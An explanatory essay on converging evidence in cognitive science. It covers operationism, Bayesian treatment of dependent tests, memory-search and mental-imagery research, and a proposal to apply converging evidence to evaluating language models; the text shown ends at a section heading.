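# Converging evidence in cognitive science, and whether it can be used to assess cognition in AI systems

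## What converging evidence is and when a second experiment helps

Converging evidence is the support a conclusion gains when several experiments, each resting on different assumptions, lead to it. Researchers in cognitive science rely on it because they cannot directly observe mental processes such as remembering or deciding. Instead, they record a key press, a spoken word, a reaction time or the direction of an infant's gaze, and infer what went on in the mind. One such inference can easily be wrong, but when several inferences that could each go wrong in a different way lead to the same conclusion, it is harder to believe that all of them are wrong.

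Psychologists have applied the principle of converging evidence to adults, infants and chimpanzees, and some researchers now propose applying it to AI systems. The basic idea is common sense, but it is hard to tell whether two experiments rest on different assumptions, because experiments that look very different can have the same weakness. A second experiment that shares the first one's weakness adds little, and it can even be a reason to be less confident than before.

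### From a response to a mental process

A parent wants to know whether a four-year-old can read. The child says every word of a picture book correctly. To conclude that she can read, the parent has to assume she worked the words out from the letters, but she has heard this book every night for a month and may be reciting it. She does just as well with a second book from the same shelf, but she may know that one by heart too. Then the parent hands her that morning's shopping list, which she has never heard. If she reads it correctly, recital is no longer a good explanation.

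Reading ability is a *construct*, an ability or trait that we can't observe directly and have to infer from performance. Working memory, the capacity to hold information for a few seconds and work on it, is another. Reading aloud from a familiar book is the parent's *paradigm*, a standard type of experiment with its own task, materials and measure. The parent's *linking assumption*, which connects the response to the hidden process, is that the child says the right words because she has decoded the letters. If she is reciting, her success is an *artefact*, a result of the task, materials or procedure rather than the process under study. Reciting would explain her success with both bedtime books, so it is a *shared confound*, one alternative explanation that covers several results.

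The second book lacks *independence*. Two experiments are independent in this sense if, when the hypothesis is false, a misleading result in one does not make a misleading result in the other more likely. The shopping list could also mislead, since the child may have overheard the parent muttering "eggs, milk, bread" over breakfast, but knowing a picture book by heart does not make that any more likely. The definition concerns only misleading results, so two tests can be independent even though a child who can read will tend to pass both.

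The same is true of any scientific test. *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* (Trafimow, 2013) restates a point familiar to philosophers of science, that a prediction depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as on the theory. A linking assumption is one of these. When a prediction fails, the theory or an assumption may be wrong, and when it succeeds, the theory may still be false and the success an artefact. A single experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct.

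### From one-measure definitions to converging operations

Early in the twentieth century, some psychologists tried to do without linking assumptions. If a construct is just the way it is measured, no assumption is needed to connect the measurement to the construct. Edwin Boring, a psychologist at Harvard, wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". The physicist Percy Bridgman, also at Harvard, gave a fuller version of the idea. He had produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had good reason to wonder what "pressure" meant at those levels. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

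Bridgman's main example was length, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). We measure a table with a ruler and the distance to the moon by timing light, and for Bridgman these were strictly two concepts that ought to have two names. When both procedures were possible and gave the same number, he thought the agreement was a practical reason to keep one name, but not evidence that they measured a single property.

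Psychologists took up the doctrine, usually under the name of operationism, more enthusiastically than physicists did. In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh traces its spread through Boring, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner and S. S. Stevens, whose two 1935 papers made it nearly orthodox within a few years. In one of the earliest applications, in 1930, the psychologist H. M. Johnson already called for a second measure. He was discussing Fechner's law, which relates the size of a stimulus to a quantity that many psychologists took to be the intensity of the sensation. Johnson objected that the quantity meant only the operations used to calculate it. Anyone who believed that it was also the intensity of a felt sensation had to specify a separate way of measuring that intensity, and then check whether the two agreed.

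A single measure can reflect more than the thing it is meant to measure. In 1936, Edward Tolman proposed an operational definition of hunger in rats. The experimenter deprives a rat of food for a set number of hours, then counts how often it will cross an electrified grid to reach some. The count, plotted against the hours without food, gives the rat's "food-demand". Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, objects that the count depends on both the need for food and the tolerance of electric shock. A rat that was less sensitive to shock would therefore appear hungrier. A second measure that doesn't involve shock would help, such as how fast rats eat their daily ration, which Skinner had been recording a few years earlier. If a treatment raised both the grid crossings and the rate of eating, a change in shock tolerance could explain only the crossings.

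That reasoning makes no sense on a strict reading of Bridgman. The philosopher L. J. Russell pointed out in 1928 that if each procedure defines its own concept, then agreement between a ruler and a triangulation means no more than a thermometer and a ruler both happening to show 37. Two rulers would also define two different concepts of length, and so would one ruler used on two different days.

*Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956), by Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen, introduced the term *converging operations* for a set of experiments chosen so that together they eliminate rival explanations of a result. On this view, each further experiment must rule out an explanation that the earlier ones left open, so adding more measures is not enough by itself.

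An early use of the method concerned "perceptual defence", the idea that people perceive emotional words less well than neutral ones because of their emotional character. Participants in such experiments recognise emotional words less accurately, but this may be a response bias, in which they see the words perfectly well and hesitate to say them. More experiments in which people read flashed words aloud would not separate the two explanations. An experiment could separate them by asking participants to say an agreed neutral word whenever they saw an emotional one, and the reverse. If they then had difficulty when an emotional word was shown, perception would be the better explanation, and if they had difficulty when they had to say one, reluctance would be. Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, judged the existing experiments mainly by whether they could eliminate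 response bias, and argued that all of them needed further converging operations to deal with a second rival explanation.

Some later writers have treated converging operations as a repair to operationism. In *Operationism again*, a reply to a 2001 article by Randolph Grace, Green argues that the two are incompatible, because if a concept is nothing apart from the operations that measure it, the operations have nothing to converge on. Green agrees that experimenters should take several different measures of whatever they cannot observe directly, and disagrees only about what this commits them to. Green seems to be right about this, since a researcher who takes agreement between two measures as evidence already assumes that there is something both could detect and either could miss.

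Psychologists soon gave the idea other forms, including a 1959 method by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske for comparing several measures of several traits in one table. Generations of students learned the idea from Keith Stanovich's textbook *How to Think Straight About Psychology*, which has a chapter on converging evidence. *Using Research and Reason in Education* (Stanovich and Stanovich, 2003), a guide for teachers, explains the principle in terms of the flaws that every experiment has. If all the experiments on a question have similar flaws, confidence should fall, because those flaws may have produced the agreement. Confidence should rise if the flaws differ, since a single contaminating factor is then less likely to have produced all the results.

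The guide also gives an example of how partial tests add up. Suppose there are five theories, A to E, of the same phenomena. One set of experiments is a strong test of A, B and C, and its results favour C and count against A and B. Another set is a strong test of C, D and E, and its results favour C and count against D and E. No experiment has compared all five theories, yet C is the only one left. If both sets had instead tested B, C and E, C would still have two sets of results in its favour, but A and D would remain as rivals because no experiment had tested them.

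### Repeating an experiment and changing it

Convergence is easy to confuse with replication, in which other researchers repeat the same experiment to see whether they get the same result. Stanovich and Stanovich treat replication separately, as a safeguard against the errors and biases of a particular investigator. It also guards against chance. A child who gets through the picture book on Monday and again on Tuesday was not just lucky on Monday, but she may still be reciting it from memory.

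*Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* summarises a related distinction drawn by the evidence theorist David Schum. He called evidence corroborative when several reports of the same event support a proposition, and converging when reports of different events support it. Two witnesses who both saw the suspect's car outside the bank corroborate each other, which makes it more credible that the car was there. A witness who saw the car and a bank clerk who recognised a voice provide converging evidence of who did it, because each observation supports that conclusion through a separate line of reasoning. Replicating an experiment is like corroboration, in that it can establish that the result is real without helping to show what the result means.

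Pooling studies does not solve this problem. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many studies to a common scale and combine them, which removes much of the statistical uncertainty of small studies. One that Stanovich and Stanovich cite combined 52 studies of training in phonemic awareness, the ability to hear and manipulate the separate sounds in words, and found that the training helps children learn to read. With that many studies, chance is an unlikely explanation. But if all the studies in a meta-analysis shared an artefact, the pooled estimate would still include the artefact's effect, even if the estimate was very precise.

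A second experiment can fall anywhere between an exact repetition and a wholly new paradigm. A researcher can keep most of the design and change only the participants, the words they read, or how they respond, for example by pressing a button instead of speaking. Each change removes the artefacts that depend on what was changed and leaves the others in place. So knowing that a result held up in five studies is not very informative without knowing how the studies differed.

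### What a second pass is worth

A small calculation shows how much hangs on independence. Suppose a researcher is undecided about whether a child has a certain ability, and gives it a probability of 0.5. There is a test that a child with the ability passes with probability 0.8. A child without it passes with probability 0.4, because of some artefact. The child passes. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as the share of all passes that come from children who have the ability:

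(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67

The child then passes a second test with the same two pass rates. If errors on the two tests are independent, a child without the ability passes both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and a child with it passes both with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The researcher's confidence rises to 0.32 / 0.40 = 0.80.

Now suppose that the same artefact causes the false passes on both tests, so that a child without the ability who passes the first always passes the second. A child without the ability then passes both with probability 0.4, instead of 0.16 under independence. A child with the ability still passes both with probability 0.64. Confidence after two passes is therefore 0.32 / 0.52 = 0.62, which is lower than the 0.67 after the first pass alone.

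The second pass counts slightly against the ability because a child who has it sometimes slips, and so has a 0.8 chance of passing again, whereas a child who is relying on the artefact is certain to pass again. Further passes on the same kind of test lower the probability of the ability further. After five passes in a row, the researcher's probability that the child has the ability would be 0.97 if errors were independent, but 0.45, below the starting point, if a single artefact caused them all.

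The result depends on strong assumptions. The researcher knows the pass rates, which are the same for both tests. An artefact that works on the first test always works on the second, and the slips of a child who has the ability are independent across the tests. If those slips also came in pairs, say because a tired child fails everything that day, the second pass would add no evidence and confidence would stay at 0.67. Because the artefact is assumed to be perfect, a child without the ability either passes both tests or fails both, so one pass and one failure would prove that the child has the ability, which would be an unreasonable conclusion to draw from real tests.

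The perfect artefact is therefore better treated as one end of a scale that measures how likely a child without the ability is to pass the second test after passing the first. The table varies this probability and keeps all the other numbers as before.

| Chance of a second false pass after a first | Confidence after two passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (the artefact behind the first pass mostly fails on the second test) | 0.94 |
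| 0.4 (independent errors) | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 (one artefact behind both) | 0.62 |

A second pass raises confidence as long as that chance is below 0.8, the rate at which a child with the ability would pass again. A partly dependent second experiment is therefore still useful, though less useful than it looks. The top row is perhaps the most useful. It shows that a second test is better than an independent one if the researcher has designed it so that a child who passed the first because of the artefact will probably fail. The shopping list is such a test for the child who recites, and Garner, Hake and Eriksen were asking for tests of this kind.

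### When one instrument beats two

The variety-of-evidence thesis in philosophy of science is the claim that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, Hartmann and Bovens (2001) showed that the thesis has exceptions. Bovens and Hartmann (2002) explain where these exceptions come from in a fuller treatment, *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*.

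Their model adds doubt about the instrument itself, which the calculation above left out. A hypothesis makes some observable consequence more likely, and an instrument checks whether the consequence holds. The instrument is either fully reliable, meaning its result is always correct, or a randomiser, which gives a positive result with a fixed probability whatever the facts are. The experimenter doesn't know which. After one positive result, the experimenter can get a second from the same instrument or from a different, independent one.

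In one of their examples, the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5. The consequence holds with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Each instrument has only a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive result with probability 0.2. The first positive result raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65. A second positive result raises it to 0.77 if it comes from a different instrument, but to 0.80 if it comes from the same one.

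In the example, using the same instrument twice gives more support because the experimenter's increased trust in it outweighs the loss of independence. A randomiser that seldom gives positive results is unlikely to give two in a row, so two in a row suggest that the instrument is reliable. They raise the probability that it is reliable from 0.2 to about 0.76. With two instruments, each gives only one positive result, which raises its probability of being reliable to only about 0.46.

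Bovens and Hartmann also derive the exact condition under which one instrument does better than two. Let *r* be the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive result. When both results concern the same consequence, the condition is that (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than one half. Both factors must then exceed one half, so the instrument must be more likely to be unreliable than not and, if unreliable, must give positive results less than half the time. That may describe a temperamental detector in a physics laboratory, but it doesn't fit the usual worry in cognitive science, which is that a flawed test is too easy to pass. If the artefact lets most people pass, *a* is high and two instruments do better.

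Another of their results is closer to the example of the child. When one instrument tests two different consequences of a hypothesis and gives a positive result for both, the second result can lower confidence in the hypothesis. This happens mostly when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument often gives positive results, and when the consequences are improbable even if the hypothesis is true. For instance, suppose the hypothesis and the instrument's reliability each start with a probability of 0.5, and an unreliable instrument gives positive results at random with a probability of 0.9. Suppose also that each consequence has a probability of 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The probability of the hypothesis rises to 0.56 after the first positive result, then falls to 0.53 after the second. Because both consequences were improbable, the more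 natural explanation for two positive results is that the instrument gives a positive result whatever it measures. This drop never occurs when the two results come from independent instruments.

When the thesis fails depends on how an unreliable source is defined. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the randomiser with a systematically biased source. This restored the thesis, though Claveau had to qualify the result once the model allowed for degrees of independence. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, describe a model in which even good sources make random errors and a biased source leans towards positive results without always giving them, as a manufacturer-funded drug trial might. The thesis can fail in this model too, but for a different reason, which is how well the biased source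 separates true hypotheses from false ones compared with the unbiased source. A biased study that rarely misses a real effect and does not report too many false ones may be informative enough that repeating it is the better choice.

All of this shows that researchers should not follow the rule "use different methods" blindly, but it is not much of an argument against converging evidence as cognitive scientists use it. Repeating a paradigm is a sensible next step when the main doubt is whether it measures anything or only produces noise. If the main doubt is that people can succeed at it for the wrong reason, repetition will not help, and the researcher needs an experiment in which the wrong reason leads to failure.

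### The proposal for language models

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, proposed applying the principle of converging evidence to language models. They argued that any one result may be an artefact of the task, the materials or the assumptions, and that consistent patterns across different tasks and measures would be stronger evidence about a model's cognition, as they are about a person's. To begin collecting such evidence, they adapted five classic experiments on memory and executive control.

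A *language model* is a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, trained to predict how a text continues. Its *training text* covers a sizeable part of what people have put on the internet, and may well include published psychological tests and their answers. The researcher gives the model a *prompt*, the input text, which contains the instructions, the question and perhaps some worked examples. The model produces its answer one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Researchers can score the answer the model writes, or they can look up the *token probability* of the correct answer, and de Langis and colleagues point to earlier work in which these two measures diverged. Many models can also do *step-by-step reasoning*, writing out intermediate steps before they answer, either because the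 prompt asks for it or because their developers trained them to, and this can change how well they do on a test. The network's computing units are called *neurons*, although they are far simpler than brain cells. Each takes in numbers from other units and passes on a number of its own. Researchers can record this activity or interfere with it. In an *ablation*, they disable or replace the activity of chosen parts of the network and see what the model can no longer do.

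## Memory search: one clear result, two rival explanations

In the 1960s Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, timed people as they decided whether a digit was one of a few they had just memorised. The response times were unusually orderly, and other researchers have since found the same pattern many times. It is still unclear what people do in those few hundred milliseconds, because two different kinds of search can produce exactly the same times.

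### Sternberg's experiments

*High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966) reported two experiments with undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, eight students saw a random series of one to six different digits, each for 1.2 seconds. After a two-second delay and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the series and another if it had not. The task was easy, and students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the important measure is how long they took to respond.

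Participants took 37.9 milliseconds longer for each extra digit (standard error 3.8), and a straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the average times. In the other experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits in mind for 120 test trials instead of learning a new series each time. Each extra digit added 38.3 milliseconds, and a straight line again accounted for 99.4% of the variance.

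Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, which psychologists call *serial* search. His linking assumption was that each comparison adds its own time to the response. On this reading, each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds, and the line's starting height, a little under 400 milliseconds, is the time for everything else, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever.

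He also inferred that the search always runs to the end. Suppose there are five digits in memory. A search that stopped at a match would need three comparisons on average when the answer was "yes", but always five when it was "no", so the line for "yes" responses would be about half as steep. In the second experiment the two slopes differed by only 1.6 milliseconds, with a standard error of 3.0. Sternberg pointed out that searching to the end might be faster than stopping at the digit, because it requires checking for a match only once instead of after every comparison.

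Other results ruled out some simpler explanations. The students said they rehearsed the digits silently, but people can say digits to themselves only about a quarter as fast as this search runs, so rehearsal was too slow to be the search. Response times also did not change when people had to remember extra material irrelevant to the response, so the increase did not come merely from the effort of holding more in memory.

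### The parallel searches that Sternberg excluded

The main alternative is *parallel* search, in which all the comparisons start together. A longer list of digits still takes longer to search if comparison times vary and the response has to wait for the slowest, just as six friends take longer to gather at a restaurant than two.

But the extra wait shrinks as the list grows. Suppose each comparison time is *exponentially distributed*, meaning that an unfinished comparison has the same chance of finishing in the next millisecond however long it has been running. The average wait for the slowest of *n* comparisons is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/*n* times the average for one. A second digit adds half the average comparison time and a sixth digit adds only a sixth, so the curve flattens. Sternberg applied an upper limit that does not depend on the exponential distribution and found that his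 students' times rose too steeply for this kind of search.

That argument works only if the comparisons don't slow one another down. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, notes that it doesn't apply to the large class of parallel searches with *limited capacity*, in which each comparison runs more slowly when there are more comparisons to make. Few psychologists seem to have noticed this at the time, but from 1969 several published parallel models that produced straight lines.

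### How a parallel search can mimic a serial one

*A note on the identifiability of parallel and serial processes* (Townsend, 1971) examined when experiments could distinguish parallel systems from serial ones, using exponentially distributed times. A simple case shows that experiments can fail completely to distinguish them.

In the serial search, each comparison finishes at rate *u*, so it takes 1/*u* on average, and the chance that it is still running after time *t* is e^(−*ut*). The comparisons run one after another, so *n* of them take *n*/*u* on average. Setting 1/*u* to 38 milliseconds gives Sternberg's slope.

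In the parallel search, the total capacity is fixed at *u* and the unfinished comparisons share it equally. When *k* are unfinished, each runs at rate *u*/*k*, and the chance that a particular one is still running after a further time *t* is e^(−*ut*/*k*). The chance that all *k* are still running is the *k*th power of that, which is e^(−*ut*). So the wait until the next comparison finishes is exponentially distributed with rate *u*, whatever *k* is.

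When one comparison finishes, the others take over its share, and each now runs at rate *u*/(*k* − 1). Because a comparison with an exponential time is no nearer to finishing for having already run for a while, the same calculation applies again from that moment. The whole search consists of *n* such waits, each lasting 1/*u* on average, so its mean is also *n*/*u*. With three items and 1/*u* = 38 milliseconds, it goes like this:

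| Wait until | Serial search | Parallel search | Average wait in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first comparison finishes | one running at rate *u* | three running at *u*/3 each | 38 ms |
| the second finishes | one running at rate *u* | two running at *u*/2 each | 38 ms |
| the third finishes | one running at rate *u* | one running at rate *u* | 38 ms |

Both searches take 114 milliseconds on average, and their times have the same distribution, because each total is the sum of three independent exponential waits with the same rate. The chance that either search is still running at time *t* is e^(−*ut*)(1 + *ut* + (*ut*)²/2), which is 0.42 at 114 milliseconds. Collecting more trials or comparing the spread of the times would therefore not distinguish them. If the parallel search also runs to the end every time, it produces the equal slopes for "yes" and "no" as well.

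Real comparison times are unlikely to be exponential, but the problem does not depend on that assumption. As Townsend recounts, later theorems established the same kind of equivalence for wide classes of serial and parallel models.

### Why more straight lines do not help

*A common short-term memory retrieval rate may describe many cognitive procedures* identifies at least three paradigms besides Sternberg's in which people respond more slowly as they hold more items in memory. This agreement is good evidence that response time depends on memory load, but a limit on capacity would produce the same slowing whether the search was serial or parallel. Townsend argues that it would be more informative if response time stayed constant as items were added, because a serial search could produce that result only by speeding up in exact proportion to the number of items.

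Some researchers have defended the serial reading as the simpler one. Townsend replied that simplicity can favour either side. In some search tasks, practice makes the line nearly flat, and a parallel search that has gained capacity is arguably a simpler explanation than a serial search that has become parallel. He also warned that researchers who call a process serial by convention soon start to treat this as a fact. For example, *Working memory load and search efficiency*, published in 2026, still describes equal slopes as the defining signature of a serial search that runs to the end, though it mentions alternative models.

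To decide between serial and parallel search, researchers needed a converging operation, an experiment for which the two explanations predict different results. *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), a commentary on simulations of scientific research, suggests that letting existing theories guide data collection, as here, may narrow the range of situations that scientists study, but cautions that the simulations depend on many modelling choices. For memory search, the risk seems worth taking, because the straight lines fit both explanations.

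### Slowing one comparison at a time

The factorial method, which Townsend and G. Nozawa developed from an earlier method by Sternberg, keeps the number of items fixed and varies how long each comparison takes. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* describes the smallest version. A person remembers two items and then sees a test item that matches neither, so both comparisons must finish before the person can answer "no". The researcher can slow either comparison by making that remembered item resemble the test item, which gives four conditions: both fast, only the first slow, only the second slow, and both slow.

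Slowing the second comparison may add a different amount to the total time depending on whether the first is slow or fast. The *interaction contrast* is the time added when the first is slow minus the time added when the first is fast. Suppose, ignoring random variation, that a comparison with the whole capacity to itself takes 40 milliseconds if it is fast and 60 if it is slow.

| Type of search | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast |
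|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |
| Parallel, at full speed | 40 | 60 | 60 | −20 |
| Parallel, each at half speed throughout | 80 | 120 | 120 | −40 |
| Parallel, taking over freed capacity | 80 | 100 | 120 | 0 |

In the serial search, the two delays add up. In the second and third rows, the response waits for the slower comparison, so a second delay adds no time to the first. With realistic, variable times it would add some, but less than the first, and the contrast would still be negative. The third row shows that limited capacity alone does not stop this method from detecting a parallel search. This is an advance over using average times, because a parallel search can also produce Sternberg's straight line of averages if each comparison keeps a steady pace within a trial and that pace drops by the right amount as the list grows.

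The last row is the mimic from the derivation above, and it matches the serial search again because the total work is the same however the search divides its capacity. With one fast and one slow comparison, each runs at half speed until the fast one finishes at 80 milliseconds. The slow one then does its remaining 20 milliseconds of work at full speed and finishes at 100 milliseconds.

The factorial method doesn't detect the mimic because the method assumes *selective influence*, meaning that slowing one comparison doesn't change the timing of the other. In the mimic, a slower comparison keeps its share of the capacity for longer and so delays the other. *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* (Townsend, Yang and Burns, 2011) lists this kind of dependency, capacity, and the rule for when a search stops among the properties that researchers have often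 confused with the difference between serial and parallel processing.

Townsend and Nozawa also extended the contrast from average times to whole distributions. For each moment after the test item appears, the researcher calculates the same contrast from the proportion of responses still to come in each of the four conditions. For a serial search that runs to the end, the curve dips below zero and then rises above it, with equal areas below and above. For a parallel search with selective influence, the curve stays below zero throughout.

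### What five people did

In 2004 Townsend and Mario Fifić applied the method to Sternberg's task. Five participants in Belgrade each memorised two nonsense syllables, such as MAL and NAM, and then judged whether a test syllable was one of them. The experimenters slowed a comparison by making the syllables sound alike. NAL, for example, takes longer to reject after MAL than after FAS. The test syllable appeared either 700 or 2,000 milliseconds after the second memorised one. Participants did up to 44 blocks of 128 trials, enough for Townsend and Fifić to analyse each person separately.

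One participant's curves looked serial at both intervals. Another's looked parallel at both, with contrasts of −37 and −43 milliseconds. The other three looked serial at the short interval and parallel at the long one, where their contrasts were −21, −27 and −36 milliseconds. So four of the five seemed to search in parallel at the long interval of 2,000 milliseconds, the delay Sternberg had used. If Townsend and Fifić had averaged the participants' data, as psychologists usually do, they would have found no interaction and concluded that the search was serial.

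The parallel results are stronger because neither a serial search nor the parallel model that mimics one by reassigning freed capacity predicts a negative contrast. The serial results rest partly on failing to find an interaction, and the mimic would produce the same curves. One of the serial results also fit the serial model poorly. The effect of the interval needs to be replicated with more people, since some earlier researchers had expected the opposite, and results with two syllables may not hold for six digits. Even so, after this experiment it is hard to maintain that everyone searches short-term memory one item at a time.

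Distinguishing a serial search from the remaining parallel model that mimics it would take another kind of experiment. Townsend describes one for briefly shown displays, in which the experimenter cuts processing short and asks for a second guess about each item. A serial search leaves at most one item half-processed, whereas a parallel search can leave several, so the two should produce different patterns of correct second guesses. In a pilot experiment, the guesses fitted the most lenient serial models but not the stricter ones. Even this design could not distinguish a parallel search from one that switches rapidly between half-processed items.

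## Mental imagery: experiments of different kinds against one shared objection

Unlike research on memory search, which produced one clear result that fitted two explanations, research on mental imagery produced several clear results from quite different experiments. These results seemed to agree, but psychologists still argued for decades about what they meant.

Most people work out how many windows their home has by picturing one room after another and counting. The *imagery debate* is about the form the information takes while they do this. Stephen Kosslyn, a psychologist at Harvard, argued that mental images are *depictive*, or picture-like. In a depictive image, each part of the object corresponds to a pattern of points, and the spatial relations among the patterns correspond to those among the parts. The points need not form a physical picture in the brain, just as a computer can store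 a photograph as numbers scattered across its memory, as long as its programs treat the right numbers as neighbours.

On the opposing view, an image is a description in an abstract, language-like code. A description of a map might include the statement that the hut is six centimetres from the well. A longer distance is then a bigger number, and nothing in the head has to be longer. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist at Rutgers University, proposed in *Mental imagery* (2002) that researchers should assume, until someone shows otherwise, that imagining uses the same code as any other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He added that he did not believe this in his "heart of hearts", but thought nobody had yet managed to say how images were different.

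### Turning an object and crossing an island

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings, each of a rigid arm made of ten cubes with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, the two arms had the same shape and differed only in orientation, by 0 to 180 degrees in steps of 20. In the other half, one arm was also a mirror image, so no rotation could line them up. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different", and were right 96.8% of the time.

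For the "same" pairs, response times rose linearly with the angle, from about one second when the orientations matched to between four and six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. Participants took no longer when the object was turned in depth than when the drawing was turned on the page, even though turning in depth changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. This suggests they were working with the solid object and not with the lines on the card. All of them said they had imagined turning one object until it matched the other, and Shepard and Metzler estimated the average speed at roughly 60 degrees per second.

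Kosslyn, Ball and Reiser (1978), in *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information*, used a map of an imaginary island with seven places, such as a hut, a well and a lake. Eleven students learned the map until they could draw every location to within 0.64 centimetres. They then pictured the map, focused on one named place, and heard a second word. If the word named another place on the map, they were to imagine a small black speck flying straight to it and press a button when it arrived. The seven places make 21 pairs, each a different distance apart, and the correlation between distance and average response time was 0.97.

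A list in memory might also produce longer times for distant places, because more items lie between them. An earlier experiment in the same paper tested this with twelve students, who pictured three letters on a line. The researchers varied the distance to the target letter separately from the number of letters in between. Response times increased with both, and distance mattered even when there were no letters in between, so a simple ordered list could not explain the result.

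Two further groups of eleven learned the island map. One group only had to decide, as fast as possible, whether the second place was on the map, and their instructions didn't mention scanning. Their response times barely correlated with distance (0.09). The other group zoomed in on the first place until the rest of the island was out of view, and had to "see" the second place before answering. Their instructions didn't mention a flying speck, but their times still correlated strongly with distance (0.89). Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that distance affects response times only when people consult their images.

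Rotation and scanning experiments use different materials and require different judgements. In both, people take longer to respond the farther something would have to move if it were physically there, as one would expect if they were inspecting and turning something like a picture.

### What people know about seeing

Someone asked to imagine a performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute. If they finish in ten seconds, we conclude that they did not do what we asked. Pylyshyn uses this example to argue that the duration comes from the waltz and what the person knows about it, so it does not show how the mind stores music.

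He thinks image scanning works the same way. To imagine something is to re-create what seeing it would be like, and people know that a speck takes longer to cross a larger distance. Participants who do as asked will reproduce that delay, so their response times will increase linearly with distance whatever code the map is stored in. Pylyshyn calls this kind of knowledge *tacit knowledge* because people can use it without being able to state it. He contrasts it with the *cognitive architecture*, the fixed mechanisms of the mind that learning a new fact does not change.

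He illustrates the difference with a box that emits short and long pulses, in which some sequences regularly come before others. The pulses are English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so an engineer would not find the reason for it in the wiring. The same box would produce a different pattern if it were sending words in another language. Pylyshyn argues that the scanning times likewise reflect how people believe the visible world behaves.

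The objection does not require participants to guess what the experimenter hopes to find, or to know how published experiments turned out, though such knowledge is a separate worry with language models. When Kosslyn and colleagues explained the hypothesis of the map experiment afterwards, no participant reported having suspected it. Other researchers asked people to predict the results of scanning experiments, and the predictions were often wrong. Pylyshyn replied that this tested people's theories about psychology, not their knowledge of what things look like. His reply is reasonable, but it means questioning participants will do little to confirm or refute the objection.

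Pylyshyn proposed a different test, which he called *cognitive penetrability*. If a pattern comes from what people believe about the task, changing those beliefs should change the pattern in a way that makes sense. With Liam Bannon, he showed participants a map with a light at each location, wired so that when one came on another went off. Participants imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the new light. The distance between the two lights had no effect on response times. In another experiment, participants focused on one place and then gave its compass direction as seen from a second place. They had to shift their attention to the second place to answer, but nothing in the task suggested a journey, and again distance had no effect.

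These experiments are converging operations. If moving across an image takes time because of how images are built, it should take time whenever attention has to move from one place to another. A defender of the picture theory could reply that the participants formed a new image each time, or worked out the compass direction without one. The group that zoomed in is harder for Pylyshyn to explain, because their times rose with distance even though nobody told them to move across the image. He could say that asking people to zoom in on one place and then "see" another invites them to imagine the view sliding across, but this, like the picture theorist's reply, is a guess about what participants did.

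Borst and Kosslyn (2008) compared scanning of mental images with scanning of visible displays and found that the rates were highly correlated. To produce this correlation from knowledge alone, people would need to know roughly how fast they themselves scan. They might know this from a lifetime of looking at things. The correlation could also arise because people who are quick in general would be quick at both tasks. The result therefore weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out.

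### Does the objection cover rotation?

The scanning and rotation experiments share a confound only if tacit knowledge explains the rotation times as well. In 1981, Pylyshyn argued that changes to the instructions and the task could critically influence both scanning and rotation. But in the 2002 article, he described rotation as "probably not cognitively penetrable" and said it was not a straightforward case of tacit knowledge.

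He explained it instead by the amount of work involved. In his account, people compare the two shapes a part at a time and in small angular steps, because working memory cannot handle the whole transformation at once. Eye-movement recordings had shown people looking back and forth between the two drawings to check particular features. With simpler figures that had distinctive landmarks, the effect of angle disappeared. Pylyshyn had also found that the apparent speed of rotation depended on the complexity of the figure and the difficulty of the comparison that followed. If people were rotating a rigid picture as a whole, it is hard to see why a harder comparison afterwards should slow the rotation.

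So the objection to scanning does not extend easily to rotation, and Pylyshyn needed a second explanation. Needing two explanations would greatly strengthen the case for mental pictures only if each were unlikely by itself, but experiments supported both.

In another experiment, Peter Slezak tested whether people can look at the result of a mental rotation. Participants memorised figures that look like something else when turned by 90 degrees, then turned them mentally and reported what they saw. None could recognise the new figure. But they could draw the original from memory, turn the paper and recognise the new figure at once. Other researchers had reported successes with simpler, more familiar shapes, but Pylyshyn suspected that participants had inferred those answers. Slezak's result is hard to explain if people inspect an inner picture much as they would a real one.

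### Anderson's mimicry argument

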